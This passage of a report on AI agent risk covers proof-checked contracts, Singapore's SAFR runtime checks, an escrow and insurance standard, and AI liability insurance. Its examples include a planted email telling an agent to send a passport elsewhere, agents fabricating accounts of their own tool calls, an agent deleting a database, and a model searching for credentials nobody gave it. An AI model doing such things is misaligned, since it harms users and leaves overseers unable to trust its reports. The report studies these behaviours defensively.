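- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A particular AI model, chosen by both parties in advance, gives the ratings.

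The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee in escrow. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating yet. The model then rates the hotel 5, and if asked again, it returns the same recorded rating. The agent books a hotel rated 8 instead. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Both calls fail because they lack a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email.

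Let v be what the agent can see, and let C(s) mean that situation s satisfies the contract. The tool's model, D(i, s, s′), lists every situation s′ that could arise during a call with input i that starts in s. Leaving aside changes while the Airlock checks the proof, which the full version also covers, the agent has to prove that for every active situation s that matches v and satisfies C:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
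- C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The first condition excludes calls the model doesn't cover. The second requires the contract to hold no matter what the tool does. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,050 keeps the total within €2,000, but not one capped at €1,150, because the total could reach €2,050.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

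Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees. *Commitment* means that the contract's constraints hold from its start until it closes, whatever the agent tries. *Completion* means that the contract can settle, and release the fee, only if the agreed goal has been met. Otherwise the contract may end without starting, or terminate under the agreed procedure, which in the example returns the €300 after a visa refusal or after 30 days. Commitment prevents some kinds of misexecution. Completion keeps the family from paying the fee for an unfinished job, but it doesn't ensure delivery.

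The guarantees rest on four assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The tool models include everything that can happen during a call.
3. The contract starts only when its constraints hold, and the Airlock's own actions keep them true.
4. The Airlock runs as designed.

None of these guarantees depends on the agent being honest or competent, which is the main attraction of the design. But they cover only whether the Airlock's records satisfy the contract. For them to hold in the real world, the records must also be accurate, the contract must specify the protection the parties want, and the agent must have no way to bypass the Airlock.

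The assumptions about outside services are probably the hardest to meet. If a hotel adds a €60 charge at the desk that its booking system never reported, the records can show €1,980 while the family pays €2,040. The proof is valid, but it relies on a wrong description of the hotel. Similarly, Yin's confirm gate failed because the real code didn't match what the proof assumed.

### Who writes a correct contract

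Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair a contract with the wrong terms. Their own example shows how easily terms can be left out. The goal requires a granted visa and a hotel booking for each of the three nights, so three different hotels would satisfy it. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked the hotels, the contract returns the €300 fee but has no step for canceling the rooms. The family could be left with nearly €2,000 of bookings for a trip it can't take.

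A family is unlikely to find these gaps by reading logical formulas. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates and reusable modules for common tasks such as payments and bookings. This is sensible because specialists could correct a missing cancellation clause once for everyone who uses the template. But whoever writes the template has a lot of influence, and a travel agency would have little reason to include terms that favor its customers. A consumer group or a card network might be a better author.

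Language models can also translate ordinary language into formal statements, but a wrong translation would then be enforced exactly as written. A user could catch some errors by asking for examples of bad trips that the contract would allow, because an example such as "three nights in three hotels" is much easier to judge than a formula.

Some terms have no formula. The hotel rating, for example, is a model's judgment of photos and reviews, and the contract treats it as true. If the model gives a noisy hotel an 8, the Airlock will allow the booking.

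### Singapore's SAFR framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has helped to develop a less formal checkpoint. In July 2026, it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial institutions and technology firms. SAFR is an industry white paper (MAS announcement, reproduced by Caproasia), not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It covers agents that act on their own, for example by making payments or approving credit, according to Fintech News Singapore.

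SAFR puts a check between an agent's decision and its execution. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes four parts: one identifies the agent, another holds the rules, a "disposition engine" decides what happens to the proposed action, and an audit log records the decision. The engine can decide to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or observe it. The decision depends on how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

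If an agent tries to pay €900 to a hotel it has never used, a proof-carrying contract would allow the payment as long as the rating and budget were in order. SAFR could escalate it just because the hotel is new, even though no rule forbids the payment. SAFR can therefore catch suspicious actions that nobody thought to prohibit. But some of its checks are probabilistic, so it can't guarantee that it will stop every forbidden action.

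Hsu and colleagues see SAFR as a complement to their scheme, which states and tests an agent's limits but doesn't enforce them during each action. SAFR could enforce those limits, and its logs could provide evidence that the agent stays within them.

The check is only as reliable as the information it receives. An agent submits an account of its tool calls with each proposed action, and Boksic reports SAFR's own warning that an attacker could make the agent fabricate a consistent account. An independent record of the calls would help. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the point is sound because an agent shouldn't supply the evidence used to check it. For the same reason, a shop shouldn't check a reconciliation against a file its agent prepared.

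MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client engagement, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). In wealth management and client engagement, the agents mainly review documents and draft material, so only the payments work tests SAFR where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

SAFR also criticizes how firms escalate decisions today. In a passage quoted by Boksic, it describes an escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A bank that adds a deadline has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. Blocking the action is the safer default for a payment to a new account, but blocking the monthly payroll could leave employees unpaid. For payroll, the bank should name a second approver and send the request early enough for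 that person to respond.

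## Deciding who pays for the losses that remain

Limits, approvals and undo steps reduce losses but don't eliminate them. The remaining losses fall on the user, whose money or data was at stake, unless a contract, an insurer or a court shifts them to someone else.

The Agentic Risk Standard, the payment standard that Hua and colleagues propose, is a detailed attempt to settle this in advance. It sets rules for who holds the money during a job and who pays if the job fails, but it doesn't make an agent more reliable.

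### A $10 exchange, step by step

Hua and colleagues use Andy's currency exchange as an example to explain the standard. Besides Andy and his assistant, the transaction involves a provider whose agent exchanges the money, an underwriter who sells cover, and an evaluator who judges the result.

1. Andy's assistant asks for $10 to be exchanged into Canadian dollars by a deadline and offers a $0.50 fee. The provider asks for $2 and the assistant accepts. Both sign a code computed from the final terms, which would change if anyone altered them.
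2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow, where neither side can take it alone.
3. The provider asks the underwriter to cover the $10 principal. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral from the provider. Andy pays the premium.
4. The provider locks up the $1. If it refuses, there is no cover, and the job can continue only if Andy signs that he accepts the whole risk.
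5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, together with either Andy or the underwriter.
6. The provider exchanges the money and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
7. The evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement. If the job passes, the provider receives the $2 fee and gets its $1 back. If it fails, the fee returns to Andy.
8. If the policy covers the failure, Andy files a claim. The underwriter pays his loss up to the policy's limit, using the provider's forfeited collateral first.

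A successful exchange costs Andy $2.20. If the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, Andy gets back his fee and the $10, of which $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. He loses only the $0.20 premium.

| Part of the standard | Non-delivery | Misexecution | Irreversible commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, evidence and evaluation | Show whether the result is missing or late | Show whether the agent departed from the terms | Show how much of the principal is gone |
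| Escrow | Returns the $2 fee | Returns the $2 fee | Returns the $2 fee but not the $10 |
| Collateral | Nothing if the $10 is intact | The first $1 of a covered loss | The first $1 of a covered loss |
| Underwriting | Nothing if the $10 is intact | The rest, up to the limit | The rest, up to the limit |

The example doesn't cover losses beyond the principal. If Andy needed the Canadian dollars for a bill due that evening, he would pay the late fee himself.

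The signed agreement also defines what counts as success, so the standard protects Andy from the provider's agent but not from mistakes by his own assistant. If his assistant had asked for Australian dollars by mistake, the provider could deliver them, pass the evaluation and keep the fee.

### Setting the collateral and the premium

The standard leaves pricing to each underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use a simple rule that starts with an imperfect estimate of the failure rate:

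p̂ = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp

Here p is the true probability of a covered failure, fn is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones, and fp is the rate at which it mistakes good jobs for bad ones. The collateral D is a share σ of the principal M:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (p̂ − m)))

D = σ × M

The midpoint m is the estimated failure rate at which the provider must put up half the principal. The steepness s determines how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The premium Π is then

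Π = p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

The underwriter would owe (1 − σ) × M after a total loss, so the first three terms give its expected payout. The loading λ is added to cover costs, reserves and profit.

With a principal of $1,000, an estimated failure rate of 5%, a midpoint of 0.20, a steepness of 20 and a loading of 20%, σ = 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The collateral is about $47, and the premium is 0.05 × 0.953 × $1,000 × 1.2, or about $57. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates, along with the probability that a provider in the simulation refuses to post the collateral.

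| Estimated failure rate | Collateral | Premium | Provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22 | $12 | 12% |
| 5% | $47 | $57 | 14% |
| 20% | $500 | $120 | 50% |
| 40% | $982 | $9 | 89% |

As the agent's failure rate increases, the premium rises and then falls, because at high failure rates the provider's collateral covers nearly the whole loss. A low premium therefore indicates a safe agent only if the collateral is also low.

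False alarms are expensive when failures are rare. If 5% of jobs fail and the underwriter wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, its estimate of the failure rate rises to 14.5%. This raises the collateral to about $250 and the premium to about $131.

Even the accurate premium of $57 would put most people off, since it is 5.7% of the sum and an exchange might otherwise cost 1%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the premium would be about $1.18. Such cover is affordable mainly for agents that are already reliable, so it can't substitute for making agents more reliable.

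### Five thousand simulated jobs

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with a median principal of about $55. The failure rate varied by job and averaged 15%. When a job without cover failed, the user lost the whole principal.

Each simulated user made a noisy estimate of the failure rate from 100 past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. When a provider refused to post collateral, half of the users went ahead without cover and the rest canceled.

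With a perfectly informed underwriter, raising the loading from 0 to 1 had these effects:

| Result | Loading of 0 | Loading of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose cover | 45% | 13% |
| Reduction in users' losses | 61% | 24% |

Higher premiums drove users away, so cover prevented fewer losses. Even at double the fair price, users' measured losses were lower than when no cover was available.

The number of failures also fell by 12% to 23%. Hua and colleagues present this as a benefit to the whole market, because collateral requirements deter risky jobs. But some of these failures were avoided only because the jobs were canceled, which left the user with non-delivery instead of misexecution.

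The largest reduction in users' losses, up to 91%, came from underwriters that badly underestimated the risk. In the extreme case, the underwriter judges every job to be good, so it always estimates the risk as zero and cover is free. In the simulation, 82% of users took the cover and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt, though a real underwriter would have stopped paying claims long before that.

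### What the simulation doesn't show

The measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums they pay. In the $1,000 example, a user without cover loses an average of $50 per job, while a user with cover loses nothing but pays a $57 premium. In the simulation, this would count as a 100% reduction in losses, although the user's average cost has risen by $7.

The cover may still be worth buying for someone who can't afford to lose $1,000. But the 61% and 24% figures measure how much loss moved from users to others, not how much users saved. With no loading, premiums equal the underwriter's payouts on average, so covered users as a group gain only what providers forfeit in collateral.

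The simulated failures are also independent, whereas real agents often share a model. An underwriter covering 1,000 jobs like the one in the example would collect about $57,000 and expect to pay out about $48,000. If a faulty model update made all the jobs fail, the underwriter would owe about $953,000.

Hua and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their results support when they discuss the underwriter's finances. With no loading, the underwriter ended with −$1,412, which they treat as proof that an actuarially fair premium can't cover its losses. But their own formulas make the expected gain on every covered job exactly zero:

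p × (1 − σ) × M − p × (M − D) = 0

The first term is the premium and the second is the expected payout. They are equal because D = σ × M, so the final balance should be positive about as often as negative, apart from some skew caused by a few very large jobs.

By this report's own rough calculation, which is not a result from the paper, chance alone would make the final balance vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $2,000, given a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 20. A balance of −$1,412 or lower would then occur in roughly one run in four. Hua and colleagues used a single fixed random seed, so this result can't distinguish an unsound price from bad luck. Running the simulation a few hundred times with different seeds would show which it was.

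Underwriters need to charge a loading, an amount on top of expected losses, because they have staff to pay and because an insurer that only breaks even on average will eventually exhaust any fixed reserve.

### A fair evaluator, loss data and careful providers

The evaluator decides both whether the provider earns its fee and whether the user can claim, so its mistakes cost money directly. If it wrongly passes a fifth of failed jobs in the $1,000 example, a user who has paid $57 for cover still loses an average of $10 per job.

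An evaluator chosen by the underwriter would have a reason to pass bad work, because each confirmed total loss costs the underwriter $953. In Andy's example, the provider submits the bank receipt, so the evaluator should get its own copy from the bank.

Underwriters also need to know how often agents fail and how much the failures cost. Hua and colleagues identify the bottleneck as risk modeling rather than payment mechanics. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) finds no mature, standardized set of insured losses for agents.

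A short track record is little help in setting a premium. By the rule of three, an agent that has completed 100 jobs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, so the right premium on $1,000 could range from almost nothing to about $35. A new model version may also make the old record irrelevant.

Insurance can make providers careless, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Suppose a provider charges $20 for a $1,000 job and could cut its failure rate from 5% to 1% with a check that costs $10. The check would prevent an average loss of $40. But the provider has only its $47 of collateral and its $20 fee at stake, so the check would save it an average of 4% of $67, or $2.68. The provider therefore has no financial reason to spend $10 on the check.

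If the underwriter can confirm that the provider runs the check, it can lower the premium from $57 to $12. The provider can then raise its fee by part of the $45 difference, which gives it a reason to run the check. Requiring more collateral would also help, but it would keep out good providers with little cash.

A dishonest user could also hire an agent they secretly control and have it "misdirect" the $1,000 to another of their own accounts. After paying the premium and forfeiting the collateral, they would be $896 ahead. Hua and colleagues leave strategic behavior to later research, but any underwriter would have to address it before selling coverage.

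Three of the six authors have a commercial interest in such payments. Two work at T54, the startup that publishes the standard's code, and one works on Virtuals' protocol for commerce between agents, which the paper cites as a model for its escrow. These interests are a reason to want an independent test, though they don't affect the formulas. T54's founder, Chandler Fang, described the paper to Lichtenberg as a first step, with detailed risk models to follow.

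### What supplier contracts leave with the customer

Most customers today have a supplier's standard contract instead of escrow and an underwriter. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that suppliers usually provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. A customer may have to bear the loss from a wrongly authorized payment even if it configured the agent correctly.

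These contracts typically cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer pays and exclude categories of loss such as lost profits and lost data. Clifford Chance cites a coding agent's deletion of a database as an example of an excluded loss.

OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under a cap like that, a shop that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, or 3% of the loss if an agent's mistake cost it $40,000. An exclusion for lost data could reduce the recovery to nothing.

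Large model suppliers protect business customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims. CSIS notes that this protection doesn't cover fraud, regulatory penalties or harm from an agent's actions.

Suppliers can reasonably argue for these limits because a model developer that charges $100 a month can't see whether the customer has connected the model to a test database or to the only copy of its orders. The customer controls that access and can keep backups. But the argument is weaker for faults that only the supplier can fix, such as a model searching for credentials nobody gave it.

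Customers who spend a lot can try to negotiate a higher liability cap, access to logs and help with investigations. Clifford Chance considers this realistic for expensive or custom-built systems but often not for off-the-shelf tools. CSIS finds that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few firms offer the leading models. The law also limits contract terms. In many countries, for example, a contract can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or remove certain consumer rights.

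### AI exclusions in business insurance

A business's existing insurance may not cover the losses that the supplier won't. Many policies were written before agents existed and don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers adding AI exclusions and narrower wording, one type of policy at a time. As a result, a business can hold several policies and find that none covers a particular loss.

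In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff's allegation alone could then remove the cover.

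CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Approval doesn't mean the insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

The general liability exclusion matters less for the failures discussed here than its publicity suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injury and damage to physical property, and Zhu calls them a poor fit for purely financial losses from bad digital output. A company that lost $5,000 to a misdirected wire would probably have had no claim under such a policy even before the exclusion.

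Cyber insurance is closer to what an agent's user needs, but it usually pays only after a security event, such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it, so there may be no such event. Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. CSIS's account is bleaker, but its evidence of exclusions comes mostly from other types of policy. In July 2026, however, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

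Money that leaves an account by mistake often falls under a separate policy, crime insurance, which most businesses don't have, according to CSIS. A crime insurer may also refuse to pay if nobody committed a crime. Before giving an agent access to money or live systems, a business should ask its broker in writing which policy would cover a mistaken transfer with no attacker involved.

### Policies that cover agents

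Insurers have begun selling policies that explicitly cover AI. The table lists several, with the highest limit made public. The announcements don't give list prices.

| Policy | Intended customer | What it covers | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability | Small and medium US businesses | Some of the business's own losses, and claims by others | None |
| Cowbell Prime One | US firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Cyber losses, including AI incidents | $10 million |
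| Armilla AI | Organizations using AI | Claims over AI errors and poor performance | $25 million |
| AIUC | Sellers and users of agents | Harm caused by an agent | $50 million |
| Munich Re aiSure | Firms whose models have a measurable accuracy | Performance below an agreed level | None |

Cowbell's AI liability policy, which goes on sale on January 1, 2027, comes closest to covering the failures in this report. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers incidents in which an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. It can compensate the business for money it can't recover, the cost of correcting wrong output, and charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

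*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) includes the insurer's examples of losses caused by AI agents. In one, an agent misreads approval records and pays suppliers twice, and one supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. In another, a bookkeeping firm's agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue over penalties and interest.

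According to the published summary, the cover for lost funds applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and failed controls. It may not apply when an employee approves a payment to the wrong account without reading it, because the action was approved and the control arguably worked as designed. The summary also includes nothing about compensation when an agent never finishes its work.

Cowbell sells the policy on a *non-admitted* basis, meaning state regulators don't approve its price and wording in advance. State guarantee funds, which pay claims when an insurer fails, generally don't cover such policies, so the insurer's own finances matter more to the buyer. New kinds of insurance are normally sold this way.

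The other policies are limited in different ways. Armilla AI (2026) raised its maximum coverage to $25 million in January and explicitly includes autonomous agents, but Zhu describes the product as cover for claims by third parties, so it might not repay a company for its own lost money. Cowbell added AI incidents to Prime One, which is primarily a cyber policy. Munich Re's product suits a fraud detector with a measurable error rate better than an agent that does a different job every day.

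Insurers can counter carelessness by checking what their customers do. Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its AI, how much authority the AI has and what controls apply. Zhu argues that permissions should be a main factor in the price, so a research agent that needs several approvals to act would cost less to insure than one that can make payments. Owners would then have a financial reason to remove powers their agents don't need.

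AIUC, a startup that combines insurance with its own standard and audits, tries to make agents fail before insuring them and bases its prices on how safe they are, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that another startup, Harbor, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on their customers' security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. AI insurers could do the same, especially while trying to win their first customers.

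Insurers also keep limits low because they fear many claims at once, since thousands of customers may use the same model. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. A small shop doesn't need a limit that high, but it needs an insurer that could still pay if all its policyholders claimed in the same week.

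### A missing report, a wrong trade and a deleted database

Suppose a shop suffers three losses. One agent never delivers a $200 report. Another puts $10,000 into the wrong company's shares, and the shop sells them for $9,000. A third deletes a database, which costs the shop $40,000 in repairs and lost sales.

| Loss | Escrow | Insurance | Legal claim against the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing report, $200 | Returns the $200 | Probably nothing, since the loss is below any likely deductible | Possible, but may cost more than $200 to pursue |
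| Wrong trade, $1,000 | Returns only the fee | May pay if the policy covers the mistake and the loss exceeds the deductible | Limited by the contract's cap and exclusions |
| Deleted database, $40,000 | Returns only the fee | May pay for repairs, and for lost sales if the policy includes them | Often excluded as lost data, or capped at a year's fees |

Escrow is the best choice for the report because it settles the matter without a lawsuit or a claims department. It works only if the two sides have agreed on what counts as an acceptable report, since otherwise they will argue over who gets the escrowed money. Escrow also covers only the $200 fee, so the shop would not recover the value of a $5,000 contract it lost because the report was missing.

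The Agentic Risk Standard would help most with the wrong trade. The shop could recover its $1,000 loss without a long dispute, provided the agreement named the right company and the policy covered the mistake. It shouldn't be compensated if the agent bought the agreed shares and their price then fell, because the shop chose to take that investment risk. An ordinary business policy suits larger trades better, because even a deductible of a few thousand dollars would exceed this loss.

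Legal liability is the least predictable of the three. The shop may blame the model's developer, while the developer blames the way the shop set up the agent. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that such disputes will extend to which side's policy should pay. Court can still be the only option if the parties arranged nothing else. A customer can win there against the business that deployed the system, as Air Canada's passenger did, even if that business can recover little from its supplier.

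Changes to European law will help only some users. The EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its revised product liability rules apply to products, including software, sold from December 9, 2026. They cover the destruction of data unless it is used for professional purposes, and they don't cover purely financial losses. A family whose photos an agent deleted might have a claim, but the shop could not use these rules to claim for its database or its lost trade.

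For the database, the shop should compare insurance with preventing the loss. Suppose the $40,000 deletion has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. A policy with a $10,000 deductible and a 50% loading would cost about $225 a year. A separate backup that the agent can't reach might cost $180 a year and reduce the loss to $2,000. The backup is the better first purchase because it also restores the customers' orders, while insurance would only pay money.
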